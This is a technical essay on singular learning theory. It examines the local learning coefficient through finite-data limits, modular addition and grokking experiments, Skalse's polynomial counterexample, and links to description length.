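The local learning coefficient (LLC) is also linked to complexity measures that do not involve a posterior. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the rank of the Hessian at any local minimum of the expected loss is at most twice the LLC. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its rank at a minimum is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward.

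Their second theorem concerns the covering number, which is the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the loss functions of all settings near a solution. (Here τ is a distance between loss functions.) For some constants C and ρ, this number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2·LLC) for τ > ρ.

Covering numbers are a standard way to bound the gap between training and test error, and this bound does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters. It gives some theoretical support for using the LLC as a complexity measure outside Bayesian learning.

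The theorems do not fully explain how the network behaves with finite data. At a typical zero-output solution of the 128-unit tanh network, the Hessian has rank 128, twice the LLC of 64. But with a million examples, only around ten of those 128 directions curve strongly enough to detect. Where all the weights are zero, the Hessian has rank zero, although the LLC is 5.65. The covering bound assumes a realizable truth and applies only above the scale ρ, so it does not describe how complexity changes as the amount of data grows when the truth is close to a singularity.

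An older measure by David MacKay, which Muta and Imaizumi also discuss, comes closer to doing this. It sums μᵢ/(μᵢ + ε) over the Hessian's eigenvalues μᵢ, so a direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above ε. Setting ε to 1/n gives a rough count of the directions we can detect from n examples, though it still misses the effects of higher-order terms.

### Free energy and λ̂ at finite n

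Defenders of singular learning theory can reply that its main quantities do not require taking the sample size n to infinity. The free energy is defined exactly at every n, and the identity relating its expected increase to the generalization error holds for any true distribution and any model. Watanabe uses this definition to compare training both layers of a network with training only the second. By Jensen's inequality, the expected free energy of training both layers is never higher than the average over networks with fixed random input weights, for any true distribution and sample size.

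Watanabe also expects the effective complexity to change with the sample size n. As data accumulate, the posterior can move abruptly from one singularity to another, and the hidden units then compute different functions. A network with fixed input weights has no such transitions.

Vaintrob agrees that the estimate λ̂ still measures the size of the low-loss region at a chosen tolerance, and that larger regions tend to go with better generalization, but objects to interpreting λ̂ as the exponent of a singularity. A commenter responded by citing *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025), which studies how modes of the data distribution affect such measurements. Vaintrob answered that the paper simplifies the training signal and does not provide a finite-data theory of the network's parameters.

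If λ already described the network accurately, one measurement would predict the error λ/n at every larger sample size. In the tanh network, however, the ceiling on λ̂ rises from about 2 to about 5 as the sample grows from 10,000 to a million examples. λ̂ can still be used without interpreting it as λ, but an estimate at one sample size then cannot safely predict the error at another.

The claim that the truth determines the complexity, for a given model and prior, is therefore correct only in the limit of large n. At finite n, complexity depends on what n examples can reveal about the truth. The learning coefficient is 5.65 for the zero function and 128 for the function that never exceeds a billionth. But if the noise has unit variance, the total divergence between the distributions of million-example datasets from the two truths is below 10⁻¹² nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability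 of any training outcome, including any range of values for the free energy or λ̂, differs between them by less than one in a million.

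## Modular addition against a random operation table

Even when nobody can calculate λ, we can test whether λ̂ changes with the target by training the same kind of network on one table that follows a rule and one that doesn't. Panickssery and Vaintrob did this at a hackathon in October 2023 and reported the results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*.

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 12 = 4. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so a table with p² entries contains the whole operation. For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob used a random commutative operation, in which the entries for (a, b) and (b, a) are equal but the table is otherwise random. With p = 25, there are about 10⁴⁵⁴ such tables.

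### The experiment

The network receives each number as a list of p digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0. An embedding matrix turns each list into a vector. The network multiplies the first number's vector by one matrix and the second's by another, then adds the results in a hidden layer. It applies the smooth activation function GELU to the sum and computes a score for each of the p possible answers. The number of parameters grows in proportion to p.

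Panickssery and Vaintrob trained on 80% of the table. For addition, they used five primes from 23 to 53 and averaged λ̂ over five runs for each. A random table's size doesn't need to be prime, so for random tables they used multiples of 5 up to 40. They estimated λ̂ with SGLD, using only the training data.

The networks trained on modular addition generalized with close to 100% accuracy, while those trained on a random operation table could only memorize. *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* reports that the weights of a network that has memorized a randomly generated operation look like complete noise.

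For addition, λ̂ grew almost linearly with p and was close to 8p. For random tables up to p = 25, it was close to 0.8p² plus a constant. Since 0.8p² is also the number of training examples, each memorized example added about one unit to λ̂. The table gives the values of these formulas without the constant.

| p | Theoretical minimum for addition, 4p | Fitted value for addition, 8p | Fitted value for a random table, 0.8p² |
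|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 53 | 212 | 424 | 2,247 |

Both fitted formulas give a λ̂ of 80 at p = 10, so that value cannot be used to tell whether a network has learned to add or has memorized. At p = 25 the random table's value is two and a half times that of modular addition. Some of these entries are extrapolations, because the smallest prime used for modular addition was 23 and the random tables stopped at p = 40. No value of p appears in both experiments, and the closest pair in the range where the quadratic formula fits is 23 and 25.

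Above p = 25, λ̂ was still clearly higher for random tables, but the quadratic fit got worse. The number of examples grows as p² and the number of parameters only as p, so the larger tables were too big for the networks to memorize well. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect wider networks to restore the fit. They also used a fairly large learning rate and short training runs, and found that the estimates were noisier when the training loss had not come close to zero.

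The ratio between the measured 8p and the theoretical minimum of 4p depends on a convention. Panickssery and Vaintrob write the volume of good settings as proportional to ε^(d/2) and call d the learning coefficient, so d is twice λ. Their minimum of 4p therefore corresponds to λ = 2p, but the usual sampling formula estimates λ itself. Unless they also doubled their estimates, the measured values are about four times the theoretical minimum, not twice. The convention does not affect the comparison between the two targets.

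### How the network adds

Networks trained on modular addition place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, and the score of each possible answer c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2. The answers 1 and 3 each score 0.31, and 0 and 4 each score −0.81. A rough count gives the theoretical minimum of 4p, because the circuit needs two coordinates to place each of the p inputs on the circle and two weights to compute the score of each of the p outputs.

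A single frequency separates the answers poorly when p is large. At p = 53, the best wrong answer scores 0.993, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Combining several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency usually scores lower at another. All the trained networks had learned at least four single-frequency circuits, which Panickssery and Vaintrob counted by looking for near-perfect circles in the embedding.

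At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, but their values of λ̂ were within about 10% of each other. The proposed explanation resembles the earlier example of a cross-shaped set of solutions. The settings that rely on each circuit form their own surface. Where two surfaces cross, the coefficient is the same as on either surface alone, just as λ is 1/2 both at the center of the cross and along its arms. Under this explanation, the factor of two between 4p and 8p might arise because the sampler stays among settings that keep two circuits working.

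This picture is incomplete, because a network with several circuits fits much better than the picture implies. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect λ̂ to be independent of the number of circuits only at intermediate levels of regularization. They also found that λ̂ rose slightly with network size, but by much less than the parameter count.

### The cost of a memorized example

In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob later explained the two growth rates by treating a network as a collection of circuits, including one for each memorized example. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* defines a circuit's complexity, roughly, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program would implement it. The circuit's learning coefficient is this complexity divided by the amount the circuit improves the loss.

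Memorizing one entry has a fixed complexity and corrects one answer out of p², so it lowers the average loss in proportion to 1/p². The ratio of complexity to loss reduction is therefore proportional to p². An addition circuit has a complexity proportional to p but improves the answer for every pair of inputs, so its ratio is proportional to p. Vaintrob ignores constant factors, so this argument predicts the powers of p but not the constants 8 and 0.8.

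The formula for λ̂ gives a rough estimate of the constant for memorization. Suppose the sampler used the usual β = 1/log n, and that its noise erases a memorized entry, leaving the network to guess uniformly among p answers. The loss on that example rises by log p, which adds log p/log n to λ̂. With n = 0.8p², this is 0.54 at p = 5 and 0.52 at p = 25, so each erased example adds about half a unit, almost regardless of p.

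The measured value was about one unit. With the same β, a λ̂ of 500 at p = 25 means that the sampled networks' average loss was 6.2 nats higher than the trained network's, while uniform guessing gives a loss of only 3.2 nats. (If the reported estimates are twice the true values, the rise is 3.1 nats, still about the level of guessing.) The sampled networks evidently no longer reproduced the memorized table. For addition at p = 53, a λ̂ of 424 corresponds to a rise of only 1.5 nats, compared with a loss of 4.0 nats for guessing.

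The estimate for a random table therefore seems to measure how many examples the sampler's noise erased, and may give little information about the shape of the loss near the memorized solution. The contrast with addition is still informative, because the addition networks kept much of their performance under the sampler's noise.

In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, Vaintrob similarly places the usual sampling temperature just above the scale at which memorized examples disappear. He proposes measuring λ̂ over a range of temperatures, since it should change as noise removes one kind of circuit after another. A commenter objected that changing the temperature only rescales the loss, which cannot change the local learning coefficient. Rescaling does leave the theoretical coefficient unchanged, but it can change an estimate made at one temperature.

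### Independent entries in a commutative table

A commutative table has p(p + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 325 of the 625 entries at p = 25. If the training set is a random 80% of the ordered pairs, it has 500 examples but only about 308 independent labels, because most pairs appear in both orders. A network that fully used the symmetry would need to store only those 308 labels.

The fit to 0.8p² suggests that the networks stored the two orders of each pair separately. They had to learn the symmetry, because separate matrices process the first and second numbers. But the number of independent labels also grows roughly as p², so the shape of the curve cannot show whether the number of ordered pairs or the number of independent labels matters. The fit is equally consistent with about 1.6 units per independent label.

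Symmetry in the table also weakens the claim that a random operation offers no possibility of generalization. With a random split of ordered pairs, about 80% of the held-out pairs with a ≠ b have their mirror image in the training set. A network could answer these correctly by memorizing the training pairs and learning that order doesn't matter. Testing for memorization requires keeping both orders of a pair in the same set, or using a table without symmetry.

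### What the truth is for a fixed table

The random operation is a fixed table of random entries, so the target is a complicated function rather than noise. A learner has to store the whole table to represent this function, so λ can be large here even though it is small for coin-flip labels.

As n grows, the learner eventually sees every entry in the table. After n random draws with replacement, the share of entries it has not seen is about e^(−n/p²). At p = 25, this is 45% after 500 draws and about 0.005% after 6,250. In the limit where λ/n applies, a Bayesian learner can predict a random table well because it has already seen every input. The λ/n formula does not describe accuracy on the 20% of the table held out in the experiment.

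The estimates also relate differently to the true distribution in the two cases. A network that has learned addition also gets the held-out pairs right, so it is close to a minimum of both the training loss and the expected loss. A network that has memorized 80% of a random table is close to a minimum of only the training loss, like the image networks trained on random labels. Treating the training pairs as the entire population would make the two losses the same, but it would leave no unseen pairs on which to test generalization.

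Even the addition task departs from the theory's assumptions. Panickssery and Vaintrob note that the data are finite, the labels are deterministic, and the number of possible answers is large relative to the sample. At p = 25 there are only 20 training examples per possible answer, while Watanabe's results assume a fixed number of outputs and an unlimited number of examples. Panickssery and Vaintrob also note that their results may not carry over to less regular tasks, because modular addition is highly symmetric.

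### λ̂ during grokking

Grokking is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers can use it to compare memorizing and generalizing solutions to the same task, with the same labels. Vaintrob suggests that memorization comes first because SGD favors circuits of low complexity, and a single memorized entry is simpler than an addition circuit, even though it improves the loss less relative to its complexity.

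Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated λ̂ at 25 points during training on addition modulo 53. Before training ends, the weights are not at a minimum, so the sampler tends to slide toward lower loss. To prevent this, they blocked movement along the direction of steepest descent at the starting point. They report that λ̂ tracked the change from memorization to generalization. A reader commenting on their post could not find the start of generalization in the λ̂ curve. The reader noted that λ̂ rose more steeply at about that time, but the falling training loss could explain this.

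The result was clearer in a later replication with the software package devinterp, where λ̂ closely followed the test loss even though it was calculated using only training data. However, the overall size of the weights, which is much simpler to measure, followed nearly the same curve, so λ̂ may provide little additional information in this case.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues averaged results over 100 runs with p = 53, using a network with 1,024 hidden units that square their input. λ̂ rose to a peak, then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy climbed sharply, as we would expect if the network moved from a more complex solution to a simpler one. The trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, followed λ̂ until the end of grokking, then rose while λ̂ continued to fall, so λ̂ measured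 more than curvature.

The size of λ̂ is much less reliable than its direction of change. When Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's settings on an identically trained model, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates should be compared only when they use the same settings, and that exact comparisons with theory are difficult.

Results can also vary between training runs. A 2026 test used a small network that compresses its inputs into two dimensions. The rank of its weights sometimes jumps suddenly, but only about a quarter of 20 runs with the same configuration showed a clean jump. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at other times. But λ̂ drifted about three times as much in another configuration that had no such jump. A change in λ̂ is therefore weak evidence of a new circuit unless other measurements also show one.

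The difference in free energy only weakly predicts when grokking will happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemical reaction rates, that the delay before grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The trend was in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak.

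*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) attributes the delay to weak gradients, which slow the weights' movement once the training loss has fallen. According to its entropy analysis, the generalizing solutions are accessible and statistically favored, but typical training still spends a long time among solutions that generalize poorly. A larger volume of generalizing solutions may therefore favor generalization without determining how soon SGD reaches it.

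### Formulas for memorizing and generalizing solutions

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the two kinds of solution in their network. With K hidden units, each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so each unit has 3p − 1 independent directions. For a typical solution that uses every unit, this gives

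λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For memorization, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights learn. The coefficient is then between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the generalizing formula gives 80,896 and the memorizing formula gives between about 2,783 and 27,136. To explain grokking, the generalizing value would have to be the lower one. However, the formulas are not directly comparable, because one counts all the weights and the other counts only the outgoing ones.

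The generalizing solution could have a smaller coefficient if it effectively used few units. With 35 or fewer units, its coefficient would be below the whole range for memorizing solutions, and with 344 or more, it would be above that range. Cullen and colleagues allow that the solution may effectively use few units, but they also found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to K, which suggests that wider networks use more units. Panickssery and Vaintrob found much weaker growth with network size, in a network with a different activation function. The measured fall in λ̂ during training is therefore better evidence than these formulas that the generalizing solution is simpler.

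Comparisons between different architectures can also reverse the expected order. Lakkapragada mentions, without giving figures, a sine-fitting experiment in which a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a smaller λ̂ than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, even though only the linear model generalized. The ReLU network had many redundant parameters, which lower λ̂ even when the learned function is poor.

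## A polynomial model that can favour the wrong functions

Lakkapragada's wide ReLU network had a low λ̂ even though it had learned a poor function. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory allows this to happen, and gave an example with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

This model computes polynomials of degree four or less. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on to the constant term, which is a product of five. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the simplest and therefore the best guess. But he says x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the parameters can move in more directions near x⁴ without changing the function. A Bayesian learner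 would then prefer x⁴ even though the model satisfies the theory's assumptions.

The example challenges an argument that Skalse found in introductions to the theory: singular solutions have fewer effective parameters, so they compute simpler functions and therefore generalize better. Skalse says that inferring a simple function from a low λ requires an extra assumption about the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting.

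### Checking the claim

To calculate λ we need a true function and a distribution of inputs. Suppose the labels have Gaussian noise and the prior is uniform over parameters between −2 and 2. If the inputs take at least five different values, they determine all five coefficients, and the excess loss K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives a rule for sums like this one, in which each term has its own parameters. The sum's learning coefficient is the total of its terms' learning coefficients, and its multiplicity is the total of their multiplicities, minus one for every term after the first.

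Suppose a coefficient is a product of k parameters. If its true value is 0, it contributes the square of the product to the loss, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = k. If its true value is 1, the correct parameter settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in one direction, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Each coefficient therefore adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ = 5/2 for x⁴, for the constant 1 and for every other true function of this kind.

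We can confirm this by counting free directions. To represent x⁴, we set θ₁ to 1 and set one parameter to zero in each of the other four coefficients, which leaves ten free directions. To represent the constant 1, we set one parameter to zero in each of the first four coefficients and require the last five parameters to multiply to 1, which also leaves ten. The mathematician Daniel Murfet listed similar settings in a comment on Skalse's post and said he was not sure which function had the lower learning coefficient.

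The two functions differ only in multiplicity. For x⁴ the five multiplicities are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so m = 15 − 4 = 11. For the constant 1 the last multiplicity is 1 instead of 5, so m = 11 − 4 = 7. The free energy contains the term −(m − 1) log log n, so it is lower for x⁴ by 4 log log n. A difference in λ would have a much stronger effect.

For this prior we can also calculate the exact probability that all five coefficients fall within 0.1 of those of a given function. The last column compares this probability with the one for the constant function 1.

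| True function | λ | m | Prior probability relative to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 2.5 | 11 | 17 |
| x³ | 2.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| x² | 2.5 | 9 | 2.4 |
| x | 2.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 1 |

The model does favor x⁴, as Skalse thought. The factor of 17 rises to 51 at a tolerance of 0.01 and to 122 at 0.001. The factor also depends on the prior. If the parameters range from −4 to 4, it is only 5 at a tolerance of 0.1, although λ and m are the same.

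Skalse also expected the model to generalize worse than a simple one without redundant parameters. The obvious comparison is ordinary quartic regression, with five independent coefficients between −2 and 2, which gives x⁴ and the constant 1 equally low probability. The 15-parameter model wrongly ranks x⁴ above the constant 1, but it makes both functions easier to learn than ordinary regression does. At a tolerance of 0.1, it gives the constant 1 about 17 times as much prior probability, and x⁴ about 280 times as much.

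With only the single training point, λ is the same for every candidate. If every input is 1, the excess loss depends only on f(1), the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes this sum at the same rate, so the perfect fits form a smooth 14-dimensional surface, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on it. The posterior still favours x⁴ over the constant 1, because both fit the example and x⁴ has the higher prior probability. In the free energy formula, this preference is part of the constant term. Murfet likewise says that the prior volume of a region affects only the constant term, while λ measures how hard it is to refine a setting that is already almost correct.

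Skalse suggests extending the example to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. If the same pattern continued, that many parameters would give a polynomial with only about 1,000 coefficients, which 50,000 points at different inputs would determine. Having more coefficients than data points would take about 1.25 billion parameters. A commenter also disputed Skalse's intuition that polynomials with more coefficients than data points generalize poorly, because on many tasks adding higher powers keeps reducing the error.

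Skalse also raises an objection about multiplicity. The extra probability near x⁴ comes from settings where several parameters in the same product are small together, as at the center of the cross in the earlier example. With the loss min(|w₁|, |w₂|), the good settings also form a cross, but its arms have the same width everywhere, so the center contains only a tiny share of the area. That loss is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorems do not cover it. Skalse points out that the loss of a ReLU network is not analytic either, although the polynomial's is.

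### A version with different learning coefficients

A small change makes λ itself favor x⁴. We replace each product with an odd power of a single parameter:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³x³ + θ₃⁵x² + θ₄⁷x + θ₅⁹

If the true value of a coefficient θᵖ is zero, its share of the loss is θ²ᵖ, and it contributes 1/(2p) to λ. If the true value is not zero, the loss is quadratic near the solution and the contribution is 1/2. With enough inputs to determine all the coefficients, this gives

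x⁴: λ = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/18 ≈ 0.89

constant 1: λ = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/14 + 1/2 ≈ 1.34

Both multiplicities are 1. For the same large number of examples, Watanabe's formula gives a Bayesian learner an error about 50% higher when the truth is the constant 1 than when it is x⁴. The prior also favors x⁴ more strongly than before, by a factor of about 70 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 540 at 0.01.

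The reason is that an error in a parameter matters much less near zero. If θ₅ is too large by 0.1, the constant term is wrong by a billionth when the correct value of θ₅ is 0, and by about 1.36 when it is 1.

This model does learn the constant 1, though more slowly than x⁴. Once the inputs determine all five coefficients, x⁴ no longer fits data from the constant function, so its lower λ cannot make the learner choose it. The model also learns both functions with less error than ordinary quartic regression, for which λ = 2.5 whatever the true function is. A polynomial with five nonzero coefficients has λ = 2.5 in this model too. So the model favours polynomials with few terms, but among single-term polynomials it favours higher powers.

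The function x⁴ is not very complex either. For a starker example, we can choose five irregular nonzero numbers g₁ to g₅, none of them equal to 1, and set the jth coefficient to gⱼ + θⱼ⁹. The polynomial with coefficients g₁ to g₅ then has λ = 5/18, or about 0.28, while the constant 1 has λ = 2.5. We can give any quartic the lowest λ this way.

The irregular numbers are now part of the model's definition, though, and a commenter on Skalse's post explains why a model that favours complex functions needs something like them. If a function occupies a share v of the parameter space, we can specify it by describing the parameter-function map and then using about log₂(1/v) bits to locate the function's region. A map with a short description therefore cannot give a large share to a function that has only long descriptions. It can still give a very small share to a simple function, and the commenter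 mentions polynomial fitting as a simple map that generalizes poorly.

### Description length

The usual measure of absolute simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function on a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). Murfet replied to Skalse that λ instead measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a particular model. One can design a model in which refining a solution takes more bits near a simple function than near a complex one. In the model with odd powers, for example, halving an already small tolerance takes about 0.89 bits for x⁴ and 1.34 bits for the constant 1.

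Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, express λ as a code length. A sender and a receiver agree on a model in advance. The sender first transmits a distribution from the model and then transmits the data, encoded with that distribution. To make the first message finite, they select a grid of distributions, spaced so that every distribution in the model is within a small divergence ε of one on the grid. A distribution gets a shorter code if more of the parameter space lies within ε of it. With ε proportional to 1/n, the message is longer than one based on the truth itself by

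λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

For 10,000 examples, the leading term in the model with odd powers is about 12 bits if the true function is x⁴ and 18 bits if it is the constant 1. If the sender and receiver agree on ordinary quartic regression, the term is 33 bits for either function. The theorem covers data with finitely many possible values, so they would have to round the labels. These figures leave out the bits needed to agree on the model, which is why the polynomial with irregular coefficients can have such a short code.

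Urdshals and colleagues also compared λ̂ with compressibility in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed more distinct values, and over a large part of training the relationship was linear, with R² = 0.98. This supports using λ̂ to compare solutions within one architecture. But λ̂ rose throughout training, so the two quantities may be correlated partly because both depend on training time. The experiment also measures how precisely the weights must be specified, not how simple the learned function is.

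λ depends on more than program length, even when the model is a universal Turing machine. *Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) considers programs whose symbols the machine sometimes misreads, and treats the error probabilities as parameters. A symbol that the computation uses adds at most 1/2 to λ, but it adds less if the program still gives the right output after a few misreadings. Of two equally long and equally accurate programs, the one that corrects errors can therefore have the lower λ. Similarly, small errors in the polynomial's parameter θ₅ have almost no effect when θ₅ is near zero.

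Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, makes the comparison with programs at finite n. A Bayesian learner that averages over programs has a total excess loss, in bits, of at most the length of the shortest program that generates the labels. For a model with continuous parameters, Bushnaq replaces program length with −log₂ of the share of the prior whose predictions match those of a good parameter setting to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. The bound also adds ε per example and a term for that setting's own errors. It holds even if the inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

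In Skalse's original polynomial, at a tolerance of 0.01 on the coefficients, locating the constant 1 takes log₂ 51, or about 5.7, more bits than locating x⁴. In the version with odd powers, it takes about nine more bits. However many examples the learner sees, the upper limit on its total excess loss differs by these same amounts, so in a model this small a modest amount of informative data can outweigh the preference for the wrong function.

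Switching from one universal Turing machine to another lengthens any program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that simulates the first machine on the second. Bushnaq asks whether translating between programs and neural networks also adds at most a constant. This is probably true for translating networks into programs, since programs can simulate networks. It is probably false in the other direction for some architectures, since not all of them can simulate a general computer. Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like a uniform prior over programs. Recurrent networks can simulate a computer with limited time and memory, as can transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq could not prove that this is enough.

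### Is the example pathological?

Jesse Hoogland, who wrote one of the introductions that Skalse criticized, replied that the polynomial is probably pathological. In the original version, doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function unchanged, and this kind of freedom exists at every parameter setting. Hoogland is more interested in freedom that exists only at some settings. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the join between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Functions with fewer bends have more of these unused joins, so in this case simpler functions do have more freedom.

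Murfet draws the same distinction in an interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). In any ReLU network, we can scale up a unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones without changing the network's function, and he agrees that the theory would be rather boring if this were the only kind of degeneracy. He is interested in the different symmetries found in different regions of the parameter space, which reflect different ways of modeling the truth.

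This reply works against the original polynomial but not against the version with odd powers, where each quartic has exactly one parameter setting, so no freedom is shared by all settings. The loss is unusually flat only where a coefficient is zero. The degeneracy is therefore local, as Hoogland wanted, but it still favours x⁴ over the constant 1.

Skalse agreed that the example is artificial and that a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Liam Carroll, another author of introductions to the theory, gave the example of a small network in which the posterior gives more weight to a solution that uses one hidden unit than to one that uses two. The exact results for low-rank matrices also fit this pattern. But Skalse held that the correlation has to be established separately for neural networks, since Watanabe's theorems also hold for the polynomials.

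Another commenter asked why this counts against the theory, arguing that if networks learn functions with a low λ rather than functions with short programs, the theory describes them better than Kolmogorov complexity does. Skalse answered that networks must usually learn functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, or they would not generalize. Skalse added that it is a mistake to say that a function has a low λ, because its λ can be high in one architecture and low in another.

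Hoogland replied that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, since it depends on the choice of universal machine, and that λ should be compared with other values in the same model. In the version with odd powers, where λ can be at most 2.5, it is 36% of the maximum for x⁴ and 54% for the constant 1. The order is the same as before, so comparing values within one model does not remove the problem.

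### One truth in several models

Hoogland also offered a "wild conjecture" that an increasing function might relate the values of λ in any two models up to a constant. Skalse objected that this could be trivially true, because λ has a minimum and a maximum in each model. The stronger claim, that two models always rank truths in the same order, is false. Reversing the powers in the polynomial, so that the constant term is θ₅ and the coefficient of x⁴ is θ₁⁹, gives a counterexample. The table gives λ for three truths in four models, all of which can represent every quartic with coefficients between −2 and 2.

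| Coefficients of x⁴, x³, x², x and 1 | Truth x⁴ | Truth 1 | Truth with five nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent parameters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Products of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 parameters | 2.5 (m = 11) | 2.5 (m = 7) | 2.5 (m = 1) |
| Powers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 2.5 |
| Powers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 2.5 |

Kolmogorov complexity gives a more stable ranking of functions than λ does. Changing the universal machine can reverse the order of two functions only if their complexities differ by less than the combined length of the programs that simulate each machine on the other. The ranking by λ can change without any such limit, because we can put the degeneracy near any function we choose.

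Within each column, the inputs, labels and noise are the same. Only the parameterization differs, and it can change λ by a factor of almost three or reverse which of two true functions has the lower λ. A low λ therefore cannot be a property of the dataset alone. In the less artificial MNIST experiment, the convolutional network usually had a lower λ̂ than the fully connected one on the same digits.

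Hoogland hopes that neural networks are less arbitrary than polynomials. In physics, very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition because they share symmetries, and something similar might make most details of a network's architecture irrelevant. Skalse replied that fully connected and convolutional networks generalize noticeably differently, as do LSTMs and transformers, and that these differences come from their parameter-function maps. Changing the optimizer usually has a comparatively small effect.

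## The objection that the puzzle has moved to the data

A low learning coefficient λ helps a network in practice only if λ is low for the truths that actually occur. For photographs and text, nobody has a description of the truth from which to calculate λ. Critics therefore object that singular learning theory replaces the puzzle of why networks generalize with the puzzle of why natural data give networks a low λ.

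### The published exchanges

An early version of the objection appeared in the comments on Hoogland's 2023 introduction to the theory. A reader asked for a procedure that takes any learning algorithm and predicts whether it will generalize. The reader argued that the procedure could not require knowledge of the truth, because anyone who knew the truth would have no need to learn. If the procedure needed only some property of the truth that a small sample reveals, the reader wanted a proof. The reader added that anyone with more samples could measure accuracy on a test set.

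Hoogland replied that dependence on the true distribution is one of the theory's great strengths. A network that can fit any labels has no useful worst-case bound, so we can discuss its generalization only relative to a particular distribution of data. Hoogland called the claim a motivating conjecture and a deep open problem. He believed that something like it must be true for learning to be possible at all, because real data, unlike noise, have structure.

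In a longer post later that year, Hoogland wrote that the automatic trade-off between fit and complexity explains how singular models can generalize, but not why any accurate solution should have a low λ. Explaining that seems to require a better understanding of natural data and network architectures. In the comments, Edmund Lau similarly said that the open questions are why networks have very singular solutions on natural datasets and how much the Bayesian results tell us about SGD.

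Murfet gave the clearest statement of the gap in replying to Skalse, by dividing the puzzle in two:

1. How can a model with far more parameters than it seems to need generalize well at all?
2. Why do neural networks, among all such models, generalize well in practice?

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving the first problem, apart from doubts about the large-n limit, the condition on noise and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. On the second problem, he wrote that the theory offers no deep reason, because we don't understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what we mean by "natural" data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that introductions to the theory had left some people believing it had solved the second problem.

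Murfet still sees progress on the second problem, because Watanabe's results relate error to geometry. He uses the Gibbs generalization error, which is the expected error of a single network drawn from the posterior and so is closer to ordinary test error than the error of the Bayesian average. For large n, the expected loss of such a network is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the networks in the posterior disagree about the training examples. To calculate it, we take the variance across the posterior of the log-probability of each training label, add up these variances and halve the expected total. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, so a single network has twice the excess loss of the average. The formula turns the second problem into the question of why networks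 have such low complexity on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but considered it more promising to study the parameter-function map directly.

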